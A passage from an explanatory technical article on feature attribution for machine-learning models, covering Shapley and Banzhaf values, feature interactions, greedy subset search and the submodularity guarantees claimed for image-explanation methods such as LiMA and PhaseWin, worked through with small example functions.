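# Finding feature subsets that matter jointly: greedy and regression-based search in attribution methods

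## What single-feature scores miss

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output in terms of its input. The output might be an image classifier's label of "goldfish" for a photograph, or a bank model's rejection of a loan application. An attribution method gives each part of the input, called a feature, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Features may be the words of a sentence, the pixels or regions of an image, or the columns of a table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes the task as decomposing one prediction into per-feature contributions.

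One score per feature is easy to read, and it fully explains a prediction if the model simply adds up the evidence from each feature. Many models also respond to combinations of features. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment model in which "not" and "bad" each lower the output, but "not bad" raises it. Separate scores for each word can't show this interaction, and a reader who keeps only the highest-scoring features may keep the wrong ones. The alternative is to search for subsets of features that matter together.

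### Masking and the value function

Most attribution methods remove features and record how the model's output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods work this way and differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they condense the measurements into an explanation.

Since a trained model usually needs a complete input, "removing" a feature normally means masking it, or replacing it with something uninformative, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can bias the explanation. For an image, it may be a black pixel or a blurred patch. For a loan applicant's income, it may be zero or, as Patel and colleagues suggest, the population's average income. Some methods draw replacement values from other examples in the data, and a few use a second model to fill in the masked part.

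Masking makes it possible to ask what any subset of the features is worth. Let N be the set of all n features, S a subset of them, f the model, x the input and x′ the baseline. Patel and colleagues define the value function as

v(S) = f(x with only the features in S kept, the others set to x′) − f(x′).

By this definition, the empty set has value 0, and the full set's value is the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Some authors leave out the subtraction, which shifts every value by the same constant and so doesn't affect comparisons between subsets. Computing v for each additional subset takes one model evaluation, which is a run of the model on one masked input. The number of model evaluations is the main measure of how much computation any method in this field needs.

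The marginal gain of feature i given S is the change in value when i joins S:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

A feature's marginal gain can be different for every subset S of the other features. With n features, each feature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal gains, which a single-feature score has to reduce to one number.

### Four ways to score one feature

The approach that needs the least computation is to score each feature by one marginal gain and ignore the rest. This can be the gain from adding the feature to the empty set, v({i}), or the gain from adding it to all the other features, v(N) − v(N without i). Scoring all n features either way takes only about n model evaluations.

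Leaving one feature out at a time can give misleading scores, as the loan model shows. Patel and colleagues describe an applicant with an income of 20,000 and a debt of 90,000, whom the model rejects. It may well be that neither a higher income nor a lower debt alone would have changed the decision. Both features then score zero, even though at least one of them clearly contributed to the rejection.

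The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the choice of a single subset. Put the features in a random order, add them one after another, and note each feature's marginal gain at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that gain over all orders. Written as a sum over subsets S that do not contain i, this is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

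*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. They require that the values of all features add up to v(N), that interchangeable features get equal values, that a feature's value for the sum of two functions is the sum of its values for each, and that a feature whose marginal gain is always zero gets zero.

The Banzhaf value is a plainer average. It counts each subset of the other features once, with equal weight:

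β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

With three features, the Shapley value gives weight 1/3 to a feature's marginal gain when it is added to the empty set or to both other features, and 1/6 when it is added to either one alone. The Banzhaf value gives each of these four gains weight 1/4. Banzhaf values need not add up to v(N), but they are useful as coefficients in a regression.

### Three small functions

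Three artificial value functions are enough to show what these scores pick up. Each has three features, which are either present or absent, and in each of them feature 3 adds 1 whatever else is there. They differ in what features 1 and 2 do:

- A is worth 3 if features 1 and 2 are both present.
- B is worth 3 if at least one of them is present.
- C is worth 3 if exactly one of them is present.

A stands for evidence that works only in combination, and B for two copies of the same evidence. C is rarer but plausible. For example, a model that detects pictures of exactly one dog would behave this way on a picture of two dogs, because masking either dog would raise its output. The values of all eight subsets are as follows.

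| Features present | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

This table is enough to compute every score by hand. In function A, feature 1 has a marginal gain of 0 given the empty set, 3 given {2}, 0 given {3} and 3 given {2, 3}. Its Shapley value is 0/3 + 3/6 + 0/6 + 3/3 = 1.5, and its Banzhaf value is 6/4 = 1.5. In function B the gains, in the same order, are 3, 0, 3 and 0. This reverses the pattern in A, but both values are still 1.5. In function C the gains are 3, −3, 3 and −3, and both values are 0.

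| Scores of features 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding alone | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Leaving one out | 3, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −3, −3, 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Best pair and its value | {1, 2}: 3 | {1, 3} or {2, 3}: 4 | {1, 3} or {2, 3}: 4 |

### Interaction, synergy and redundancy

The property that separates the three functions is interaction, the part of a subset's effect that is not the sum of the effects of its smaller parts. For two features i and j, with the features in T already present, Patel and colleagues define it as

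v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

For features 1 and 2, this comes to 3 in function A, −3 in B and −6 in C, whether or not feature 3 is present. A positive interaction means synergy, where the two features are worth more together than separately. A negative one usually means redundancy, where their evidence overlaps. The interaction is negative in B because the features are pure duplicates, so the second adds nothing. It is lower still in C because the second feature also cancels what the first one added. The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so these are all of order two. The same formula extends to larger groups, with alternating signs over all their subsets.

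Real data often contain both synergy and redundancy. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study a model that predicts house prices from longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but predict well together, because the model needs both to identify a location. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone but adds almost nothing once the model has the coordinates.

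König and colleagues measure how much of the target's variation over a whole dataset a subset of the features can explain, rather than measuring a single prediction. With such a value function, redundancy can come from correlations in the data as well as from the model, and the two effects can even cancel. In one of their constructions, two correlated features enter the target both as a sum and as a product. Each feature alone explains exactly half of the variance, and the two together explain all of it. Two independent features that are simply added would give the same three numbers. So we may not be able to tell why features cooperate even from the complete table of subset values, though we can tell which subset has the highest value.

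### Three separate faults

Complaints about single-feature scores tend to run together three problems that have different remedies.

One mistake is to give a score of zero to a feature that matters. Adding alone does this to features 1 and 2 in function A, and leaving one out does it in B. Shapley and Banzhaf values average all of a feature's marginal gains, so they avoid the mistake in A and B, but in C the gains cancel and the averages are zero. In C, adding alone gives 3 and leaving one out gives −3, so either of these cruder scores would alert a reader that features 1 and 2 have an effect.

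Single-feature scores also don't show which features belong together. The Shapley values of A and B are identical, although one function contains a synergy and the other a redundancy. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that one cannot assess synergies or redundancies from individual Shapley values. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that forecasts bicycle rentals from the weather. If the effect of wind depends on the temperature, separate scores for wind and temperature do not reveal the dependence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an extreme case, a model with d features in which every feature has the Shapley value f(x)/d, whatever value the feature itself takes. A function that stays at zero until the last of its d features is present has this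 property, because each feature is equally likely to come last in a random order.

Single-feature scores can also lead users to choose a poor set. Many users of attribution want a short list of features, and the obvious method is to take the k features with the highest scores. For k = 2, the Shapley and Banzhaf values lead to the pair {1, 2} in both A and B. This is the best pair in A, but in B it is worth 3 while {1, 3} is worth 4, because features 1 and 2 carry the same evidence and feature 3 adds something new. No rule that uses only these values can pick the best pair in both cases, because the values are the same in A and B. Any such rule must choose the same pair in both, or randomize in the same way, and no pair is best in both.

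These faults do not always occur together. In function A, leaving one out gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 3, 3 and 1, which overlook nothing and lead to the best pair. But a plain sum with those same values for the three features would get the same scores, so the scores do not show whether there is synergy. In C, the Shapley values overlook two features, yet the top two scores still give a best pair, because feature 3 comes first and either of the others completes a best pair. Leaving one out finds a best pair in all three functions, but in B this is partly luck. Features 1 and 2 score zero there, and a fourth feature with no effect at all would also score zero and tie with them for second place.

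*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) distinguishes feature attribution from feature selection, which looks for a set of features that represents the reason for a prediction and contains nothing superfluous. It reports that features irrelevant for selection can receive higher Shapley values than relevant ones. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still consider the use of Shapley values in explanation provably unrigorous, and favour methods from formal logic. That verdict is harsher than the small functions warrant. An average of marginal gains is a reasonable measure of how much a feature contributes on average, though it was never designed to choose a subset.

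### Insertion and deletion AUC

Researchers commonly judge feature rankings by insertion and deletion, two measures from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers. Insertion starts from a masked image and adds pixels back in order of importance. Deletion starts from the complete image and removes pixels in the same order. Each measure plots the model's probability for the class being explained against the fraction of pixels added or removed, and the score is the area under the curve (AUC). A good ranking makes the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early, which gives a high insertion AUC and a low deletion AUC.

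Petsiuk and colleagues begin insertion from a blurred image because a sharp-edged patch on a plain canvas can itself look like an object, such as a balloon if the patch is oval. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

A ranking that scores better on insertion can score worse on deletion. In function B, inserting features in the order 1, 2, 3 produces the values 0, 3, 3, 4 and an area of about 2.67 (joining the points by straight lines and setting the width of the whole curve to 1). The order 1, 3, 2 produces 0, 3, 4, 4 and an area of 3, which is better. For deletion, the order 1, 2, 3 gives 4, 4, 1, 0 and an area of about 2.33, while 1, 3, 2 gives 4, 4, 3, 0 and an area of 3, which is worse. Features 1 and 2 carry the same evidence, so adding either one gives its full contribution to the output,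 but both must be removed to eliminate that contribution. In function A, 1, 2, 3 is better for insertion and 1, 3, 2 is better for deletion. Whenever features interact, the best ranking depends on whether one wants a small set that produces the output or a small set whose removal eliminates it.

### The XOR dataset

The idea that features can matter only in combination is much older than attribution. It comes from feature selection, the practice of choosing which variables to give a model before training it. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

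Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, concluded that "two variables that are useless by themselves can be useful together." In their example, they drew points from four clouds at the corners of a square and assigned the clouds to two classes by the XOR rule, so that diagonally opposite clouds share a class. The classes overlap completely along either axis alone but are easy to separate using both axes, though not with a single straight line.

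In its simplest form, the dataset has two binary features and four equally likely cases. Whether a feature is 0 or 1, the label is 0 in half of the matching cases and 1 in the other half, so one feature alone gives no information about the label. The two features together determine the label, giving one bit of information, enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. As a function of the subset, the information is 0 for the empty set and for each single feature, and 1 for the pair.

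This is the pattern of function A on a smaller scale, not that of C, even though C's rule is an exclusive or. C applies the exclusive or to which features are present, while the dataset applies it to the features' values, and having both features present never hurts. The Shapley and Banzhaf values of each feature are therefore half a bit, not zero. However, an XOR model can also produce the pattern of C. If one explains the model's output for the single input (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline, keeping either feature alone raises the output to 1, and keeping both returns it to 0.

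Nearly a decade earlier, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, had used a variant with redundancy added. Their Correlated XOR has five binary features. The label is the XOR of features 1 and 2, feature 4 is always the opposite of feature 2, and feature 5 is always the opposite of feature 3. Feature 1 together with either 2 or 4 determines the label, and features 3 and 5 are useless. Under one definition in use at the time, a feature is relevant if its value alone changes the probability of the label, and none of the five qualifies. Under another, a feature is relevant if removing it from the full set changes that probability, and only feature 1 qualifies. These definitions are older forms of the two single-feature scores, adding a feature alone and leaving one out. John and colleagues proposed calling feature 1 strongly relevant, because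 nothing can replace it, and features 2 and 4 weakly relevant, because each contributes given some subset of the others.

The example also shows that the two averages behave differently when features are merged. For features 1, 2 and 4, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of a bit, and the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. If features 2 and 4 are treated as a single feature, its Banzhaf value is 1/2, the sum of their separate values. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but their separate Shapley values add up to only 1/3. Patel and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf value for text partly because it is stable under such merging, since one program may keep "isn't" as one unit and another may split it into "is" and "n't".

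### Why not try every subset

The direct way to find the best subset of features is to evaluate every subset. This takes eight model evaluations for three features and about a million for 20, which is feasible for a fast model. With 50 features, a modest number of regions for an image or words for a paragraph, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ subsets, and a computer that ran the model a thousand times per second would need more than 35,000 years to evaluate them all. Even if the subset size is fixed at 10 in advance, there are about ten billion subsets, and explaining one prediction would take about four months at the same speed.

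Guyon and Elisseeff note that the corresponding problem in feature selection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in manageable time as the number of features grows. Computing exact Shapley or Banzhaf values for an arbitrary value function also requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets, but those values are averages, which a few thousand random subsets can estimate fairly well. Random subsets can't be relied on to find a maximum. Suppose the label is the XOR of ten particular features out of 50, meaning that it records whether an odd number of them equal 1. Then every subset that lacks any of the ten carries no information about the label. A random subset contains all ten about once in a thousand draws, and a random subset of exactly ten features is the right one about once in ten billion. A practical search therefore has to assume some structure in the value function, for example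 that marginal gains shrink as the subset grows, or that only a few small groups of features interact.

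## Greedy selection of image regions, and whether it is guaranteed to work

Greedy forward selection is the simplest search that relies on such structure. It starts from the empty set. At each step, it computes the marginal gain of every remaining feature and adds the one with the largest gain. It never removes a feature. The first k features added are the greedy choice of size k, so recording the order of additions gives a subset of every size from a single run.

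With a budget of two features, greedy search works on function B, where features 1 and 2 are duplicates. The gains at the first step are 3, 3 and 1, so the search takes feature 1 (or 2, since they tie). Given feature 1, feature 2 adds 0 and feature 3 adds 1. The search ends with {1, 3}, which is worth 4, and no pair is worth more. A ranking by fixed scores would have selected both duplicates because it doesn't recalculate the gains after the first pick.

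In function A, features 1 and 2 work only together, and the initial gains from features 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 1. The greedy search picks feature 3, after which features 1 and 2 each add nothing, so it ends with a pair worth 1 although {1, 2} is worth 3. The loss could be far larger, because the search would still start with feature 3 if features 1 and 2 were worth 1,000 together and nothing apart. Part of the difficulty is asking for an ordering. The best single feature in A is 3, but the best pair is {1, 2}, so no ordering is best at both sizes.

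To order all n features, the search computes n gains at the first step, n − 1 at the second, and so on down to 1, for a total of

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2.

For 49 features, greedy selection computes 1,225 gains, whereas an exhaustive search would have to consider about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ subsets. If v itself is the score, each gain takes one new model evaluation, because the value of the current subset is already known from the previous step.

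### LiMA

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy selection to explain image models. Its method, LiMA, extends one published under the same main title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The 2024 version needed a saliency map, a heat map of important pixels, and its results depended on the quality of that map. LiMA needs no such map and divides the image directly. By default it uses superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and most of the experiments use 49 of them. It can also use a regular grid or Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects and their parts.

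LiMA then searches for regions that maximize an objective with four terms:

- Consistency is the similarity between a target and the internal features that the model computes when only the regions in S are visible. For a model that matches images with text, the target is the model's encoding of the class name.
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity when the regions in S are hidden and the rest of the image is visible.
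- Confidence is 1 minus the normalized entropy of the model's output. It is 0 if the model considers all classes equally likely and 1 if it is certain of one.
- Effectiveness adds up, for each region in S, the distance between its features and those of the most similar other region in S.

Chen and colleagues weight the four terms by 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01, so the last two have little effect. Moving from complete uncertainty to complete certainty adds only as much to the score as a rise of 0.0025 in consistency. Two of the terms are meant to address the problems of functions A and B. Collaboration is there to catch regions that do little alone but are indispensable in a group, and effectiveness, which has the smallest weight, is there to avoid regions that repeat each other.

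To save computation, LiMA fills the ordering from both ends. Each round, it scores all remaining regions and adds the best one to the front, as in ordinary greedy selection. It then considers a fixed number of the regions with the lowest gains and adds to the back the one that gives the lowest objective together with the regions already there. LiMA never reconsiders a region it has placed at the back. This is risky when regions are synergistic, because a region that adds nothing until its partner is selected has a low gain in the early rounds.

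With 49 regions, the two-ended search scores 805 candidates instead of plain greedy search's 1,225, and Chen and colleagues report that it is 1.6 times as fast. Explaining one prediction of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, still took about nine seconds on a single graphics card, compared with two seconds for RISE, the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues.

LiMA turns its ordered list of regions into a heat map. The first region gets a fixed baseline score. Each later region gets the previous region's score minus the absolute change in the sum of the consistency and collaboration scores when it was added. Two interchangeable regions therefore get different shades unless adding the second changes nothing, so the order is more reliable than the differences in shade.

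For each model, Chen and colleagues tested LiMA on 5,000 correctly classified photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. The table gives insertion AUC (higher is better), then deletion AUC (lower is better).

| Model explained | RISE | 2024 version | LiMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.535 / 0.162 | 0.675 / 0.135 | 0.744 / 0.093 |
| ImageBind | 0.470 / 0.153 | 0.665 / 0.138 | 0.746 / 0.128 |
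| ResNet-101 | 0.492 / 0.110 | 0.506 / 0.064 | 0.654 / 0.057 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.535 / 0.201 | 0.628 / 0.139 | 0.696 / 0.083 |

The advantage is smaller on two sets of face photographs, where LiMA's insertion scores are only 2 to 3 per cent above the best of any earlier method outside this line of work, and its deletion scores are only 2 to 6 per cent below the lowest. Chen and colleagues suggest that aligned faces involve fewer complex interactions. Results also depend on how the image is divided into regions. Using Segment Anything instead of superpixels doubles the deletion AUC for CLIP to 0.191, because some of the segments are too large. For misclassified images, Chen and colleagues looked for regions that would make the model confident of the correct class, and the highest confidence they reached was on average 86 per cent above that of the best competing methods. All these measures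 resemble what the search maximizes, which gives it an advantage over methods built for another purpose.

### The two-sided score

Consistency and collaboration form a pair: one measures what the chosen regions can do alone, the other what the model loses without them. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, study this combination in a plainer form, with equal weights and no other terms:

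F(S) = v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S).

Gu and colleagues describe the two parts as sufficiency and necessity. Each candidate now takes two model evaluations, one with the subset kept and one with it removed. A full greedy ordering therefore takes n(n + 1) evaluations, which is 2,550 for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100.

In function A, v({1}) = 0 and removing feature 1 lowers the output from 4 to 1, so F({1}) = 0 + 4 − 1 = 3. Feature 2 also scores 3, and feature 3 scores 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. The pair {1, 2} scores 6, each pair containing feature 3 scores 5, and all three features together score 8. Every subset's score is the sum of its features' individual scores.

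Function B gives the same scores as A. In B, feature 1 alone has a value of 3, and removing it from the full set leaves the value at 4, so F({1}) = 3 + 4 − 4 = 3. The scores of the other subsets match too. Greedy search on F therefore picks {1, 2} in both functions. This is the best pair in A, which greedy search on v missed. In B it is the wrong pair to keep, with a value of 3 instead of 4, although it is the better pair to remove. The score adds together how well a subset produces the output and how much removing that subset reduces the output.

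The agreement between A and B is no accident. When feature i joins S, F rises by

[gain of i in v, given S] + [gain of i in v, given all features outside S except i].

Every other feature is present in exactly one of these two gains. If v contains interactions between pairs of features but none of higher order, each of the feature's interactions therefore counts once. The total is then the same for every S and equals twice the feature's Banzhaf value. In functions A and B, the Banzhaf values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so the totals are 3, 3 and 2. In function C, where features 1 and 2 cancel each other, the Banzhaf values are 0, 0 and 1, so the totals are 0, 0 and 2.

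So if only pairs interact, greedy search on the two-sided score sorts features by their Banzhaf values, and the first round is enough to determine the full order. The previous section showed that no rule using only those values can find the best pair in both A and B. Interactions among three features remain in F, so the search can still respond to some combinations. Gu and colleagues remark that the second term compensates for higher-order interactions and makes the score better suited to ranking. For pairs, that term cancels both synergy and redundancy completely.

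Changing the weights does not solve the problem because, ties aside, no choice of weights leads the search to the best pair in both A and B. Suppose v(S) has weight 4 and v(N) − v(N without S) has weight 1, the ratio in LiMA. In A, feature 3 then scores 5 and features 1 and 2 score 3 each, so the search starts with feature 3 and misses the best pair. In B, it starts with feature 1 and then adds feature 3, because {1, 3} scores 17 and {1, 2} scores 15. Greedy search on v behaved the same way. The search finds the best pair in A only if neither weight is more than twice the other, and in B only if one weight is more than twice the other.

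### The 1 − 1/e guarantee

Greedy search has a well-known guarantee for functions that are monotone and submodular. A function is monotone if adding a feature never lowers its value. It is submodular if a feature's marginal gain never grows as the subset grows, or equivalently, if no pair of features has a positive interaction, whatever else is present. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that if such a function has a value of 0 for the empty set, the greedy subset of size k has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest value any subset of that size can reach.

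To prove the guarantee, let O be the best subset of k features and S the features chosen so far. Since the function is monotone, S and O together are worth at least as much as O. Since it is submodular, adding all of O to S gains at most the sum of the gains from adding each member of O separately. At least one member of O must therefore have a gain of (v(O) − v(S))/k or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step thus closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to v(O). After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

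For k = 2, the guarantee is 75 per cent of the best value. Function B meets both conditions, so greedy search was certain to reach at least 3 out of 4, and it reached 4. Function A is monotone but not submodular, and greedy search reached only a third of the best value. Function C is submodular but not monotone, because adding feature 2 to feature 1 lowers its value from 3 to 0. Greedy search still finds a best pair in C, although the theorem does not guarantee this. When both conditions hold, the guarantee suits attribution well because it applies to every prefix of the ordering, and therefore to the whole insertion curve.

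Chen and colleagues built LiMA on this theorem. Their paper states two lemmas, that the objective is submodular and that it is monotone, and both assume that the added region "is contributing to model interpretation". From these they derived a bound of 1 − 1/e − ε for the two-ended search, where ε shrinks as the search considers more candidates for the back of the list. The assumption is too weak to guarantee submodularity. In function A both features contribute, yet the gain from feature 2 rises from 0 to 3 once feature 1 is present. Submodularity is also hard to reconcile with the collaboration term, which is meant to catch regions that matter only in a group.

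### Why the two-sided score cannot be submodular

Gu and colleagues show that the problem goes deeper for the two-sided score. Write out F for a subset and for its complement, and add them:

F(S) + F(N without S) = [v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S)] + [v(N without S) + v(N) − v(S)] = 2v(N).

Everything except v(N) cancels, so the sum is the same for every S. Whatever a subset gains in score, its complement loses.

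A feature's gain in F is therefore the same whether it is added first or last. Adding feature i to the empty set changes F by F({i}) − F(∅), which by the identity equals F(N) − F(N without i), the gain from adding i last. If F is submodular, the gain from i cannot grow as the subset grows, so its gain given any subset lies between its first and last values. Those two values are equal, so the gain never changes. The same holds for every feature, so F is a sum of one fixed number per feature, with no interactions.

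Gu and colleagues reach this result by a slightly different route. They apply the definition of submodularity to the complements of two sets and find that the inequality reverses, so F must also be supermodular, meaning that gains never shrink, and only a plain sum can be both. The theorem therefore makes the 1 − 1/e guarantee useless here. The guarantee does not apply if F has interactions, because F is then not submodular, and if F has none, sorting the features by their individual scores gives the exact optimum without a search.

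Functions A and B fall in the second category, since their scores are sums of 3, 3 and 2. They also show that finding the exact maximum of F may not be enough, because greedy search finds it in B and still returns the wrong pair.

Gu and colleagues construct a more extreme case. Take n regions in a row, and let v count the pairs of neighbouring regions in which exactly one is present. This v is submodular, and choosing every other region gives the maximum of n − 1. But a subset and its complement always have the same value, and the complete set has value 0, so F is 0 for every subset and gives the search no basis for choosing between regions. If the search breaks ties from left to right, v never rises above 1. The example is artificial, though with two regions it has the same form as features 1 and 2 in C. It shows that even a guarantee for F would need a further assumption linking F to v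 before it applied to the model's output.

### Which published objectives the theorem covers

The theorem applies to a score with two terms that have equal weight and measure the same quantity. Gu and colleagues use this score in their experiments, both for their faster search and for the greedy search they compare it with. They say that LiMA and Visual Precision Search (VPS), a related method for object detectors, also use it.

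The attribution is only approximate for LiMA, which has four terms and weights the main two at 20 and 5. With unequal weights, the two-sided part can be submodular and still contain interactions, as it is in B. Let g be the interaction of two regions in v when the regions in S are present, and h their interaction when all the other regions are present instead. The weighted score then has interactions 20g − 5h and 20h − 5g. For the score to be submodular, neither can be positive, so g ≤ h/4 and h ≤ g/4. Together these give g ≤ g/16, so g cannot be positive, and by the same argument neither can h. Apart from its two small terms, LiMA's objective can therefore be submodular only if v is, and a single synergy between two regions anywhere in the image is enough to violate this condition.

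VPS comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, describe its objective as the sum of a clue score, which rewards regions that let the detector locate the object, and a collaboration score, which rewards the drop in detection when those regions are removed. If the two scores have equal weight and use the same measure of detection, the theorem covers VPS exactly. To handle images unlike the training data, Gupta and colleagues replace LiMA's confidence term with one based on how the model responds to small random changes in its weights, and add the same term to VPS. The theorem as stated covers neither modified objective, though Gupta and colleagues still call both submodular.

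Other researchers have given up the claim. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), who include LiMA's first author, use its search in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* to train image models to rely on the same evidence when a picture is flipped or rotated. Their objective combines consistency, confidence and collaboration. Because it depends on the model's nonlinear responses, they do not assume strict submodularity, and they rely on the method's empirical record instead of a formal guarantee. Gu and colleagues likewise abandoned the submodular reasoning of their earlier conference paper.

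Searching on v alone would avoid the theorem, but the guarantee would then require the model's output to be monotone and free of synergy, which is implausible for image models. Chen and colleagues counted how often adding one region changed the output by more than 0.5. They compared 1,000 correctly classified images with 1,000 misclassified ones for ImageBind, a large model that handles images, sound and text. Drops of this size, which violate monotonicity, were more common in the misclassified images. Large jumps in either direction were also more common in large models trained on web data than in models trained on ImageNet alone.

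### Response curves

Greedy search provides a test for submodularity. If a function is submodular, the gains along its greedy ordering never increase. For example, the region chosen at step 5 had at least as large a gain at step 4, when the search chose another region whose gain was at least as large as that. The curve of the function's value against the number of regions must therefore be concave, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. If the curve becomes steeper at any point, the function is not submodular.

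Gu and colleagues drew such curves for two models on the same image. Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a written description, gave a roughly concave curve with some local violations, which suggests that the regions are mostly redundant for this model. Florence-2, a general vision-language model that can also locate objects, gave a strongly convex curve. It stayed low at first and rose faster as more regions were added, which is characteristic of synergy.

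The test is strict only if the curve shows the function that the search maximized. Gu and colleagues plot the response as regions are inserted, but their search uses the two-sided score, so small violations can appear even if v is submodular. For example, in function B, greedy search on F adds features 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and v rises by 3, 0 and 1. The irregularities in the Grounding DINO curve are therefore weak evidence against submodularity.

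The Florence-2 curve is stronger evidence against submodularity. If v is submodular, a region's gain when added alone is at least its gain when added last. The two-sided score is the sum of these two gains, and the first region chosen has the highest score, so its gain when added alone must be at least the final region's gain when added last. The curve's last step therefore can't be larger than its first, even when the two-sided score sets the order. The Florence-2 curve is convex, so its last step is larger than its first. But both curves come from a single image, so they can show that submodularity sometimes fails, but not how often it fails or how much greedy search loses when it does.

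### Why greedy search does well anyway

In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, greedy search nearly always has the best insertion scores. For CLIP, it reaches 0.824 on correctly classified images, compared with 0.676 for the best method that does not search. Their explanation is that the output tends to rise as regions are added, and that insertion AUC is higher when the rise comes early. At each step, greedy search adds the region that raises the output most, so it does well on this measure whether or not the function is submodular.

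This is plausible, but it explains only a high score on one measure and doesn't show that the chosen regions are the best ones. Taking the largest immediate rise at each step also does not always give the largest area under the curve. In function A, greedy search on v orders the features 3, 1, 2 and has an insertion AUC of 1.33, while the order 1, 2, 3 reaches 1.67 even though its first step gains nothing. Greedy search could miss a better ordering for the same reason with Florence-2, where synergy seems to dominate. Checking this would require comparing the greedy ordering with the true optimum, which is possible only for images divided into a few regions.

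Gu and colleagues also offer a replacement for the lost guarantee. They assume that the regions fall into blocks, such as the parts of an object, and that the first region chosen from each block brings a large gain while further regions from the same block add little. Under a few more assumptions, they prove a bound close to 1 − 1/e for a faster variant of greedy search. But the block assumption conflicts with the symmetry of F, which gives a region the same gain whether it is added first or last. If a block contains several regions, each of them must bring a small gain when added last, and therefore also when added first, where the assumption requires a large gain. The guarantee can therefore apply to the two-sided score only if every block consists of a single region.

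## PhaseWin: greedy search with fewer model evaluations

Plain greedy search uses most of its model evaluations on regions it doesn't choose, including those that have scored poorly from the start. PhaseWin is faster because it reuses old scores and updates the scores of only a few promising regions at a time. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), written for the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, introduced it for object detectors. The longer 2026 paper by Gu and colleagues extends it to image classifiers and captioning models.

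### One phase, step by step

PhaseWin begins each phase with a global scan, which computes the gain of every available region. It accepts the region with the highest gain. Of the other regions, it keeps those whose gain reaches a fixed share of the highest, discards those at or below a much smaller share, and defers the rest to the next phase.

PhaseWin then works through the kept regions in order of their gains in the scan, considering only a small group, called the window, at a time. Accepting a region can change the gains of the others, so PhaseWin re-scores each region before accepting it. If the new gain is less than a set fraction of the last accepted gain, the phase ends. Otherwise PhaseWin accepts the region or postpones it. Postponing is meant to avoid poor early choices.

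In the supplement to the conference paper, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a ratio of 0.6 or 0.7 for keeping a region. The ratio for discarding one is 0.025 with 50 regions and 0.01 with 100. The following example uses six regions with invented gains, ratios of 0.6 and 0.025, a window of two regions and an exit fraction of one half. It leaves out postponement.

| Region | Gain in the scan | Decision | Gain when re-scored | Result |
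|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | accept | – | first in the ordering |
| 2 | 80 | keep | 75 | second |
| 3 | 70 | keep | 60 | third |
| 4 | 65 | keep | 10 | phase ends |
| 5 | 30 | defer | – | next phase |
| 6 | 2 | discard | – | – |

The limits are 60 for keeping a region and 2.5 for discarding one. Regions 2 and 3 enter the window first. Region 2 still gains 75, more than half of 100, so PhaseWin accepts it and moves region 4 into the window. Region 3 gains 60, more than half of 75, so PhaseWin accepts it too. Region 4 largely repeats the evidence of the first three regions and now gains only 10, which ends the phase.

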